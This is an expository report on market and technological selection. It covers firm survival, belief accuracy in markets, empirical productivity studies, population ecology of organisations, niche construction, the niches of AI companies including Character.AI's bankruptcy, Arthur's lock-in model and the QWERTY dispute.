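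Dutta and Radner show that investors will fund the second kind of firm as long as the going rate of return is lower than the best that firms could offer, which leaves entrepreneurs some slack. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that do not maximise profit. The result depends on assuming that a firm without capital has failed, whereas a real one might raise more or find a buyer. It also concerns the very long run, and 74 years is long enough for most industries to change beyond recognition. Still, it refutes the idea that maximising profit and surviving are the same thing.

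Market power can also stop profit-maximisers from being the best survivors. Suppose two firms share a market and earn 10 each. One then increases its output so much that its own profit falls to 8 and its rival's to 5. It earns less than before, but it is now more likely to outlast its rival because it earns more than the rival does. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour and shows that it can make Friedman's conjecture fail wherever firms are large enough to affect each other's profits.

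### Whether accurate beliefs win

A related claim is that financial markets transfer wealth from people with false beliefs to people with true ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this holds. They first assumed *complete* markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event. Who survives in the long run then depends only on how accurate people's beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their taste for risk.

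Suppose two traders, Ann and Bob, bet with each other on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Ann believes the probability of heads is 0.5, and Bob believes it is 0.6. Under the simplest assumption about preferences, that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, each toss multiplies the ratio of Ann's consumption to Bob's by the probability she gave to the result, divided by the probability he gave to it. Heads multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, and tails by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One head and one tail together raise the ratio by about 4 per cent, so over many tosses Bob's share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

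Now let Ann value next year's consumption at 95 per cent of this year's, and Bob at 98 per cent. Each round then also multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.98. After one head and one tail, the ratio has fallen by about 2 per cent. Bob takes over the market despite his false belief because he saves more. Accuracy decides the outcome only when people are equally patient. Blume and Easley found that the market then favours people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose starting assumptions do not rule out the truth. Among these people, it favours those with fewer unknowns to estimate, since they spend less time being wrong. Blume and Easley showed in a later paper that these conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient.

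When markets are *incomplete*, the result no longer holds, and tastes start to matter. Suppose someone wrongly expects a run of bad years. If she can buy insurance against them, she will pay too much for it and lose money to people with more accurate beliefs. If she can't, she may save more instead and grow rich because of her mistake. How much she saves depends on how she feels about risk. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can insure against most of what may happen to a career or a business. A fortune is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and so is a firm's survival, since its founder may have hoarded cash because of a mistaken view of the future.

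### How strongly markets select in practice

These models show only what could happen, so economists also follow thousands of real firms over time. Most of their data record a firm's revenue but not its output, so a bakery that charges high prices looks as productive as one that bakes more bread with the same staff. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2005; journal version 2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem by studying eleven products that hardly vary in quality, including concrete, white bread, block ice and petrol. American censuses recorded both the quantities and the revenues of the plants that made them. The sample had 17,669 observations, and about a fifth of plants closed between one census and the next, five years later.

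A plant with physical productivity one standard deviation higher was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close. For demand, meaning how much customers would buy from the plant at a given price, the figure was 5.0 points. Markets therefore selected for demand about four times as strongly as for efficiency. Higher demand may partly reflect better service and partly a good location or a lack of nearby rivals.

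Measuring productivity by revenue also hid part of the effect of efficiency. Efficient plants tended to charge less, and new plants charged less than old ones, so revenue figures understated the productivity of both. Productivity in these industries grew by an average of 5.1 per cent over five years. The replacement of closing plants by new ones contributed 0.9 points of this when measured by revenue, and about 1.35 when measured by physical output. Most of the growth, between 3.4 and 4.0 points, still came from improvement inside plants that stayed open.

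*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covered far more industries, with 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. It split each industry's labour productivity growth into improvement within firms and shifts of employment between firms, much as the Price equation does. In the median industry, these shifts made up 10 per cent of that growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany. A negative figure means employment moved towards less productive firms.

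These firms differed greatly in productivity. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one the same distance below. Since the firms differed this much, the small selection term must reflect weak selection pressure. The pressure was not reliably stronger in particular industries either. Shifts between firms accounted for 57 per cent of productivity growth in French textiles, but their contribution was negative in the textile industries of the other three countries.

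Dosi and colleagues then tested directly whether productive firms sell more in later years. Productivity explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth, depending on the country, compared with the 3 to 5 per cent that *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) had reported for French and Italian firms, using a method that leaves out a firm's average productivity. Changes in productivity accounted for nearly all of the explained variation. Firms grew in years when their productivity was improving, but being consistently more productive than competitors brought hardly any extra growth, which is the study's strongest evidence against a theory in which the better variant spreads.

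This evidence may understate selection for two reasons. The data do not show whether a firm closed or only stopped filing accounts, so they leave out entry and exit, where Foster and colleagues found much of the effect. They also measure productivity by revenue. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, filled part of the gap by following a representative group of new American firms. More productive firms survived more often, but more profitable ones did not, and the two measures together explained only a modest part of the variation in exits. It is odd that profit matters so little to survival, but one possible reason is that many good firms begin by losing money, which makes early profits a poor predictor of a young firm's prospects.

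Concrete has become the standard test case for what drives such results. It sets within hours, so plants sell only to nearby customers, and the country contains hundreds of separate markets. *Market Structure and Productivity*, by Chad Syverson, found that where plants are close together and customers can easily switch, the least productive plants are missing and average productivity is higher. This looks like selection, but it seems to work slowly. *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry* (Collard-Wexler, 2011) estimated that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th, yet their closure rates differ only a little. Owners keep unproductive plants open because they cannot recover the money spent building them, and a good year may follow a bad one.

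Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, studied the same industry to find out whether competition removes bad plants or makes plants better. He tested whether customers shift to productive plants faster in competitive markets, and corrected for the plants that had closed. He found no evidence that selection was stronger in competitive markets. Instead, plants facing more competition became more productive, perhaps because their managers paid closer attention or specialised. This report classes that as learning, and the threat of failure may improve an industry more than actual failures do.

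### Whether firms can accumulate adaptations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that selection among companies does not accumulate small improvements over many generations, as natural selection did in building the eye. Companies compete, vary and die, but their offspring do not resemble them closely enough. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied into a new company. Copying DNA introduces only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. That is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, and for another gene that depends on it to arise afterwards.

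How much selection can improve firms depends heavily on how faithfully new firms copy existing ones. Suppose selection improves some trait by one unit in each generation, and new firms keep a fraction *h* of the improvement over the industry's ordinary practice that the firms they copy have made. The total gain levels off at h/(1 − h) units, which is 1 unit if new firms keep half, 9 if they keep 90 per cent, and 99 if they keep 99 per cent.

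Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the ones we see are better than average. He compares this to the night sky, where stars that burn out quickly are harder to find. New stars do not copy the long-lived ones, so stars never become better at lasting. People design the complicated features of companies, and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information about which designs to keep.

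Commenters on the post pointed out that companies can copy a good idea without reproducing. This is Alchian's mechanism, and how well it supports the comparison depends on how well companies copy. One commenter answered that American manufacturers had been slow to adopt statistical quality control, a set of methods for catching defects, despite decades of promotion from the 1930s onwards.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in India. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants free consulting to help them adopt 38 standard management practices, such as recording why machines broke down. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had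 spread to other firms, despite the productivity gains.

Franchises are the strongest counterexample. A chain gives every new branch a manual, training and inspections, so the branch copies the business much more faithfully than a rival could by watching. Winter and colleagues reported in 2012 that outlets of a large American franchise were more likely to fail if they added their own products to the standard format. But most of a chain's improvements come from its head office, and branches have little chance to pass on improvements of their own.

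On the evidence, Yudkowsky seems right that selection alone could not have produced anything as intricate as a modern supply chain. But another commenter on his post observed that selection can matter a great deal without building anything complex, because a single round is enough to make a rare existing type common. For example, a market can fill up with reckless lenders during a boom if a few are there at the start and grow faster than the rest.

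### Bankruptcy as an outer check

The essayist Gwern Branwen agrees that companies do not replicate, and asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* what markets are good for in that case. Large companies plan their operations instead of running themselves as markets, and some use software to solve logistics problems with millions of variables. If planning works so well inside a company, it is not obvious why an economy needs markets.

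Branwen's answer is that planning and selection have opposite faults. A business whose only feedback was whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of information about millions of decisions, and could not tell whether it failed because of its accountant or its choice of city. Companies therefore rely on faster signals, such as daily users or sales per branch. These signals are far more informative, but they can be wrong, and a company can improve all of them while heading for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, but it directly tests whether a business is viable, which the faster signals only approximate. Companies whose internal targets no longer match reality eventually run out of money.

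He finds the same two levels in a system that DeepMind trained to play a team version of the video game *Quake*. Each of 30 agents did most of its learning through a fast process, based on points scored during play. But an agent can collect points while its team loses, so a slower process selected for winning. After each set of matches, it replaced agents that had won less with altered copies of those that had won more. It also adjusted how much each agent valued the different kinds of points, so that learning from points would lead to more wins.

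The comparison is a good one, but companies lack the copying step. Replacing a losing agent with a near-perfect copy of a winner takes a moment, whereas a failed company leaves a gap that a different kind of company may fill. Branwen therefore expects markets to maintain a baseline, with modest improvement at best. He also calls bankruptcy an uncheatable test, but it is uncheatable only as a test of solvency. A company can stay solvent because it is efficient, because it has a monopoly, or because customers keep buying from it anyway, as the concrete and bread plants show. The test can also be slow. Sears, the American department store chain, declined for decades before it failed, and during that time its managers could keep pursuing whatever met their internal targets.

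## Niches in markets and how competitors create them

In the two-firm example based on Nelson and Winter's model, firm B's growth eventually ruins firm A because both sell the same goods to the same customers. If A had enough customers whom B could not reach, A could survive despite being less efficient.

### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists call A's fate *competitive exclusion*. Two species that live on the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely in a constant environment, because the one with even a slight advantage takes over. The principle is usually named after Georgy Gause, a Russian biologist of the 1930s. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model, show how much two competitors must differ to coexist.

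Suppose a town has enough trade for 100 burger stalls if nobody sells noodles, or 80 noodle stalls if nobody sells burgers. Let B and N be the numbers of each. The overlap, *a*, is the harm that an extra stall of one kind does to the other kind, as a fraction of the harm it does to its own. The two kinds multiply at these rates per stall, where r is the rate in an empty town:

- burger stalls: r × (1 − (B + aN)/100)
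- noodle stalls: r × (1 − (N + aB)/80)

If a = 1, noodle stalls stop multiplying when the town has 80 stalls in total, but burger stalls keep multiplying until it has 100. Noodle stalls then close until none remain. If a = 0.5, the town settles at 80 burger stalls and 40 noodle stalls, because each stall competes mainly with others of its own kind, so the weaker kind can survive.

A few noodle stalls can get started in a town full of burger stalls only if the overlap a is below 0.8, so that 100a is less than 80. At an overlap of 0.7, the town ends up with about 86 burger stalls and 20 noodle stalls. If burger sellers then cut their costs until the town could support 120 of them, the limit would fall to 0.67, below the actual overlap of 0.7, and the noodle stalls would disappear even though their own costs and customers had not changed.

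Any two competitors differ in some way, so when both survive, it is easy to invent a niche for each afterwards. Testing whether niches explain their survival requires estimating how much they overlap before anyone knows who survives. Market conditions can also change before one competitor drives out another, as the unproductive concrete plants that stay open for years suggest.

### The population ecology of organisations

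The sociologists Hannan and Freeman, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), brought this kind of model to the study of firms, unions and other organisations. Most theorists at the time thought organisations change because managers see what is happening and adjust. Hannan and Freeman thought strong inertia limits this adaptation. A firm has money sunk in its plant, its managers have incomplete information, and departments resist changes that would cost them staff. Outside the firm, laws restrict entry to new markets, and customers may distrust a company that suddenly does something else. If firms seldom change much, an industry changes mainly because old ones close and different ones open.

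Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection itself produces inertia. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. This requires stable procedures, which are hard to change. The claim applied to an organisation's core features, such as its mission, technology and main market. A firm counts as inert if these change more slowly than its surroundings.

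Hannan later developed a prediction about the number of firms of a given kind, which ecologists call *density*. When a kind of firm is new, banks hesitate to lend to it and few people know how to run one. Each additional firm makes the kind more familiar, so more open and fewer fail. Beyond some point competition outweighs familiarity, and both trends reverse. For example, if N firms exist, the number founded each year might be

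4 × exp(0.02N − 0.0001N²)

This gives 4 foundings a year at the start, about 11 when there are 100 firms, 4 again at 200 and about 1 at 250. In many industries, foundings have risen and fallen in roughly this way. But the model uses N to stand for both legitimacy and competition, and measures neither directly. A new technology that spreads until it runs out of new customers could produce the same curve.

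### How large firms leave room for small ones

The number of American brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to George (2002) in an account for Stanford's business school. Before this increase, the industry had seemed to be consolidating into a few giants, as might be expected from economies of scale. The largest brewers dominated the market throughout. In 1985, the sociologist Glenn Carroll had proposed an explanation for such cases, based on a study of newspapers, which he called *resource partitioning*.

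Imagine 100,000 beer drinkers spread over seven tastes, from lightest to darkest.

| Taste | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkers (thousands) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

A large brewer can appeal to any three neighbouring tastes. At first one brewer covers tastes 2 to 4 and another covers 4 to 6, which leaves 10,000 drinkers for other breweries. The first brewer gains a small lead, its costs per bottle fall, and it drives the second out of business. It then moves to tastes 3 to 5, where it can reach 70,000 drinkers instead of 60,000, which leaves 30,000 at the edges. If small breweries need 2,000 customers each, there is now room for fifteen of them instead of five.

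The result depends on the large brewer being unable to cover all seven tastes. *Resource partitioning revisited* (Reis, Negro and colleagues, 2012) gives examples of such limits. A newspaper could add pages for immigrants who read another language, but it would have to include those pages in every copy it printed and delivered. A television channel can show only one programme at a time.

For beer, the limit is largely cultural. Carroll and Anand Swaminathan argued in their 2000 study that many craft beer drinkers want their beer to come from a small, traditional brewery. Large brewers launched speciality beers, some of them as good as the originals and more consistent, but this did not stop small breweries from spreading. George recounts that some large brewers hid their connection to these beers and that craft brewers tried to expose it. In Hong Kong, people associated home brewing with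 uneven quality and poor hygiene, so being small did not have the same appeal.

Carroll and Swaminathan tested the theory on foundings and closures among mass producers, microbreweries, brewpubs and contract brewers, which sell speciality beer but rent the equipment to make it. According to *Why the microbrewery movement?*, AcaWiki's summary of the study, the main prediction is that more specialists open and fewer close as the market becomes more concentrated. Carroll and Swaminathan's evidence strongly supported the theory. The number of breweries kept growing. *Did the MillerCoors Joint Venture Strengthen the Craft Beer Revolution?* (Azar and Barriola, 2023) counts 413 breweries in 2000, far fewer than George does, and 4,733 in 2019.

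The American wine industry followed a similar course. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, reports that the number of wineries fell from 989 in 1940 to 330 in 1967, then rose to 1,327 in 1990. Most of the new wineries were small "farm wineries". Meanwhile, the four largest firms' share of capacity grew from 23 to 52.4 per cent. By one estimate, a winery making three million cases a year spent only 41 per cent as much per case as a winery making 5,000, so the small wineries can hardly have survived by charging less.

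Much else changed in the decades when concentration rose, so its effect is hard to isolate. Congress cut the tax on small brewers in 1976 and legalised home brewing in 1978, and either change could have encouraged new breweries regardless of what the large brewers did. Italian television provides a cleaner test. Between 1992 and 2003 Italy had six national broadcasters, whose combined dominance hardly changed while the similarity of their programmes did. In the beer example, this is as if both large brewers survived and moved to tastes 3 to 5, which would also leave 30,000 drinkers unserved.

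Reis and colleagues found that when the national broadcasters' schedules overlapped more, fewer local stations failed. The effect was larger for stations in multi-local consortia, whose programmes appealed to some of the national audience, than for purely local ones. More stations also entered the consortia. Since the number of national broadcasters stayed the same, the greater overlap alone appears to have made room for the other stations.

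### How much firms adapt

The main objection to population ecology is that firms change more than the theory allows. Most productivity growth in the industries that Foster and colleagues studied came from plants that stayed open, which is hard to explain if organisations are inert. Hannan and Freeman could answer that a bakery may become more efficient without changing its core. But that answer weakens the theory if ecologists count every change they observe as outside the core.

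Carroll's theory of resource partitioning can be tested more specifically against an older theory by the sociologist Amos Hawley. Hawley held that firms that lose in the centre of a market move to its edges, while Carroll expected them to die and new firms to take the edges. Swaminathan found no record of any mass producer of wine turning into a farm winery. The losers closed or sold out to other mass producers, as Carroll expected. However, several states limited how much a farm winery could produce, which kept mass producers from converting. The wine industry is therefore weak evidence of what losers do when the law lets them move.

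In *Dynamics of niche width and resource partitioning*, Dobrev, Kim and Hannan found that competition in the centre of the market made carmakers in Britain, France and Germany more likely to disband, and also led them to change the range of the market they served. These changes then contributed to partitioning. Because Hannan was one of the researchers, the finding is a substantial concession to the critics. By about 1990 many ecologists had already begun to study changes within firms as well as births and deaths of firms.

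Large firms can also adapt by entering the specialists' segment of the market. In wine, Swaminathan found that this harmed specialists when mass producers established an identity that worked in both segments. He examined two ways of doing this, advertising more and selling more brands. Large firms found beer drinkers harder to win over. *Organizational processes of resource partitioning* (Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, 2002) distinguishes four sources of protection for specialists: location, customisation, hostility to mass production, and the status that customers gain from unusual purchases. A large firm might overcome the first by opening a new branch, but hostility to mass production is harder to overcome because the firm can't easily stop being large.

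### Niche construction

When mass producers began buying craft breweries, the remaining independents promoted independent ownership as a mark of real craft beer, and so helped to create the taste that protected them. Biologists call this kind of process, in which a population alters the environment that then selects it, *niche construction*. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed the idea in *Niche Construction* (2003). For example, a beaver's dam creates a pond, which the next generation inherits along with their parents' genes, and the pond affects which traits help them.

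Lewontin had put the point in two equations in the 1980s. Let O stand for the organisms and E for their environment:

- dO/dt = f(O, E)
- dE/dt = g(O, E)

In the first equation, how organisms (O) change depends on both the organisms and their environment (E). The second would conventionally contain only E, since climate and geology were assumed to change independently of organisms. Including O in it means that organisms also change their environment. Critics reply that biologists have long studied such feedback under other names, and Richard Dawkins objected to applying the term "niche construction" to side effects that don't benefit the organisms that cause them. The distinction also matters for technology, since a product can change its surroundings in ways that help or hinder its own spread.

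Cars changed cities in ways that mostly encouraged more driving. For example, if a bus route needs 500 passengers a day to cover its costs and 150 of its 600 daily passengers buy cars, the route closes. The other 450 then have a reason to buy cars too, even if they preferred the bus. Over the twentieth century American cities widened roads, restricted where people could walk across them and required new buildings to provide parking. Shops and houses moved further apart, which made walking less practical. Such feedback can lead to lock-in, where early adoption makes a technology hard to displace even by a better one.

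Website owners have begun to make similar changes for AI agents, programs that browse and buy on a user's behalf. Pages designed for people contain menus and layout that an agent has to process. In 2024 the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that sites add a plain text file, llms.txt, to guide language models to their main content. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard that lets shops take orders from agents, and Google announced another with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026. The following month Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, introduced a service that converts pages into plain text when an agent requests it.

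Some of this may have little effect, since John Mueller of Google said in 2025 that he knew of no AI service that used llms.txt. Other site owners are making their pages harder for AI to use. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025, and Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity that November over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site. An agent that identifies itself and uses an approved payment standard may do well under such restrictions, while an equally capable agent that doesn't gets shut out. Showing niche construction in the full sense would require comparing which agents gain users before and after sites change.

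### The niches of AI companies

AI developers depend on different resources too. Companies with frontier models, the most capable ones, need customers who will pay for difficult work and investors who will fund very large training runs. Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters for anyone to download. These models suit users who want low prices or control over their own data, but the developer earns nothing when someone else runs a copy, so it needs another source of money, such as a cloud business. An open-weight model can remain in use after its developer has closed.

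Data from late 2025 suggest that open-weight and closed models served partly separate markets. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many competing models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. Roughly half of that open-weight traffic was role-play. Among businesses, the investment firm Menlo Ventures put the open-weight share at 11 per cent, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and OpenRouter's users are not typical of the whole market, so it remains uncertain how much the two markets overlap.

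Companion apps depend on the time people spend talking to artificial characters. Character.AI, the best-known of them, attracted a lot of that time but earned relatively little from it. Its roughly 12 million monthly users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimated its annual recurring revenue at about $30 million in July 2025 from some 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 per user. Sacra estimated that the rival app Replika earned $24–30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, or $12–15 per user.

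Long conversations also cost money to generate, so the most devoted users could cost the most to serve. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it was losing $8–9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. At its subscription price of $9.99 a month, it would have needed at least 800,000 more subscribers to close that gap, even if serving them had cost nothing.

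Character.AI had problems besides poor revenue. *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts that Google had hired its founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Families sued, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm, and in early 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November of that year, partly because of regulatory pressure. According to Infobae, more than 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts had a declared age under 18. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

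So companion apps may still have a viable niche despite the bankruptcy. Replika's higher revenue per user suggests that a smaller service can charge more, though this doesn't show whether it makes a profit. General chatbots may compete for the same users. PYMNTS's research found that people tend to stay with the first chatbot they encounter, which makes it harder for a specialised app to become their main one.

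Character.AI's app may outlast the company. In early December 2026 a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for it with a bid worth about $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. If the court approves the sale, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and the new owner will have to earn more from each conversation than it costs.

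## How technologies inherit, recombine and become locked in

If the sale of Character.AI goes through, the app will continue under people who had no part in building it. Technologies often outlive the firms that made them because engineers inherit designs from drawings and finished products, parts from suppliers, skills from the colleagues who trained them, and code from whoever published it. A single product can draw on all of these sources. An electric bicycle takes its frame from older bicycles and its lithium-ion cells from a line of batteries first used in camcorders and laptops. The family tree of such products is a network, because its branches join as well as split.

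In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that every new technology combines existing ones and can then become a component of later ones. The jet engine, for example, combined compressors, turbines and combustion chambers. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs, while twenty can form 190.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in 2006 with a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random. When a circuit performed one of a list of useful tasks, the program kept it as a component for later circuits. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, which allow about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions, so a blind search for the right one would be hopeless. The program succeeded because simpler adders were also useful,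 so it had kept them as components.

### Improvement without full understanding

People can also keep a design that works without knowing why. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* gives the example of Polynesian explorers, who would have been more likely to survive long voyages in better boats, and so to pass on the design.

Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich looked for signs of this in 2008, using records of canoes from 11 Oceanic cultures. They compared 96 functional features, such as how builders attached the outrigger, with 38 decorative ones. Most changes to a working hull make it worse, so selection should remove them and keep hulls similar from one island to another. Changes to the carving don't make a canoe more likely to sink. They found that the functional features had changed more slowly than the decorative ones.

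Selection at sea may not be the reason canoe hulls changed less than their carvings. Builders who copied their teachers' hulls exactly but improvised the carving would produce the same pattern even if no canoe ever sank. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* makes this objection and adds that neither kind of feature fits a family tree. If islanders borrowed designs from their neighbours, similar hulls may also reflect contact.

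In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, French students worked in chains of five to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, moving four weights along the wheel's spokes, and the next student saw the last two designs and their speeds. Speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on where the wheel's centre of gravity was at the start. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later students were no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In a second version, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels did not improve any faster, because most theories covered only one of the two factors and the next student then paid less attention to the other.

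According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, the participants all knew some physics from school and formed ideas about how the wheel worked. So the experiment shows that a design can improve without full understanding, but not that it can improve without any. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another study with the same set-up in which understanding did help. Each chain was also a single line of descent, so no wheel replaced a rival from another chain. The process was closer to trial and error shared among five people than to selection in a population.

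People who copy a technique without understanding it may also struggle to adapt it. Generations of cooks have prepared manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by steps they could not explain. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that such a recipe works as long as conditions stay the same, but that someone adapting it will often need to know what each step is for.

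### Telling selection from drift

If canoe carvings made no difference to survival, they may have changed by drift. In 2004 Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan used a simple model of drift in culture. In each generation, nearly everyone copies a random person from the previous generation, and a few people invent something new. After a while a few variants are very common and most are rare, even though none is better than another. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan found the same pattern in first names, prehistoric pottery and patents. A name's popularity is therefore not evidence that parents have a particular reason to prefer it.

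Random copying also makes numerical predictions. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* credits Fraser Neiman with first applying a test from genetics to archaeological finds, in his case decorated pots from southern Illinois. Suppose a region has 100 potters, and each has a 1 per cent chance of inventing a new design instead of copying one. The key quantity is twice the number of potters multiplied by the rate of invention, which is 2. Under random copying, a sample of 100 pots should then contain on average

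2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4 + … + 2/101 = 8.4 designs

and two pots picked at random should match about one time in three. If one of eight designs covers 90 of the 100 pots, two pots will match more than 80 per cent of the time, which suggests that potters favoured that design or preferred whatever was common. If all eight designs are equally frequent, pots will match only one time in eight, and potters may have been avoiding common designs.

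A good match with the random-copying model is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because other processes can produce similar figures. In 2017 James O'Dwyer and Anne Kandler tested the model on a complete record of Australian baby names. It fitted the popular names but not the rare ones. A model in which parents tend to avoid new names fitted both. Many earlier studies covered only the most popular variants, so they could not have detected the difference.

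### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In random copying, popularity doesn't make a variant better. Many technologies, however, improve with use, because engineers learn from experience, suppliers make compatible parts and more people know how to operate them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how this improvement can make the effects of small accidents permanent.

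Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time, in random order, and each make a permanent choice. Half prefer A and half prefer B. The payoffs below depend on *a* and *b*, the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The figures come from Puffert's *Path Dependence*, which adapts them from Arthur.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
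| People who prefer B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so each choice moves A's lead over B up or down by one, as if by the toss of a coin. Once A leads by 21, even those who prefer B do better with A. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens for B if it gets 21 ahead.

One of the two is certain to win eventually, after 441 adopters on average, but nobody can say at the start which one it will be. If A leads by x adopters, its chance of winning is (x + 21)/42, so a lead of 7 raises that chance from a half to two thirds.

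The better technology can lose. Suppose that people who prefer A get 12 from it at the start instead of 10. When the two technologies are equally common, A is now worth 10 on average across both groups and B is worth 9. B has to lead by 41 adopters to win over the people who prefer A, while A still needs a lead of only 21 to win over those who prefer B. B nevertheless wins 34 per cent of the time.

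Arthur's second example produces lock-in without chance. Everyone has the same tastes. Technology A gives each new adopter a payoff of 10 + 0.1a and B gives 4 + 0.3b, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and so on. The first 100 adopters receive a total of 1,495, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

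The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that someone could profit by preventing this. A firm that owned B could pay early customers to choose it and charge more later. In the example, it would have to make up the difference for only the first 20 customers, at a total cost of just over 63, because after that B's payoff is at least as high as that of an unused A. That is a good investment if 100 customers stand to gain a total of 390. But the firm has to act early, because the same campaign costs about 207 once 50 people have chosen A.

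The argument requires B to have an owner who knows how good it will become. Puffert points out that the best-known cases involve poor foresight, and that Arthur assumed technologies nobody owned. Lock-in also requires returns that keep rising. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which contains an earlier version of the model, Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off. They will usually share it if wider use raises costs, as it does for hydroelectric power once engineers have dammed the best sites.

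### The QWERTY dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes developed the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s for a machine whose typebars jammed when neighbouring ones moved in quick succession. When typing schools later began teaching touch typing, they used QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. In David's account, this kept out better layouts, such as the one August Dvorak patented in 1936.

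Sholes's QWERTY layout worked well at reducing jams, which could happen when neighbouring typebars were used in succession. The typebars hung in a circle, so their order differed from that of the keys. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, counted how often typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would have used two neighbouring typebars in succession. The count was 146 with QWERTY and 5,599 with the letters in alphabetical order. Later machines kept the layout even though they didn't have the jamming problem.

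The main dispute is over how much typists lose by using QWERTY. David relied on a US Navy study from the Second World War, which reported that retraining on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) still repeats the study's figure of about 74 per cent for the gain in output. Liebowitz and Margolis found a copy of the study for their 1990 paper *The Fable of the Keys*, and described it for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words a minute. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent, starting from 29 words a minute.

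The two groups' gains were not comparable. The Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared averages of the first four and last four tests, which hid part of its improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

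The results of a 1956 government study favoured QWERTY. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have questioned the role of the study's director, Earle Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

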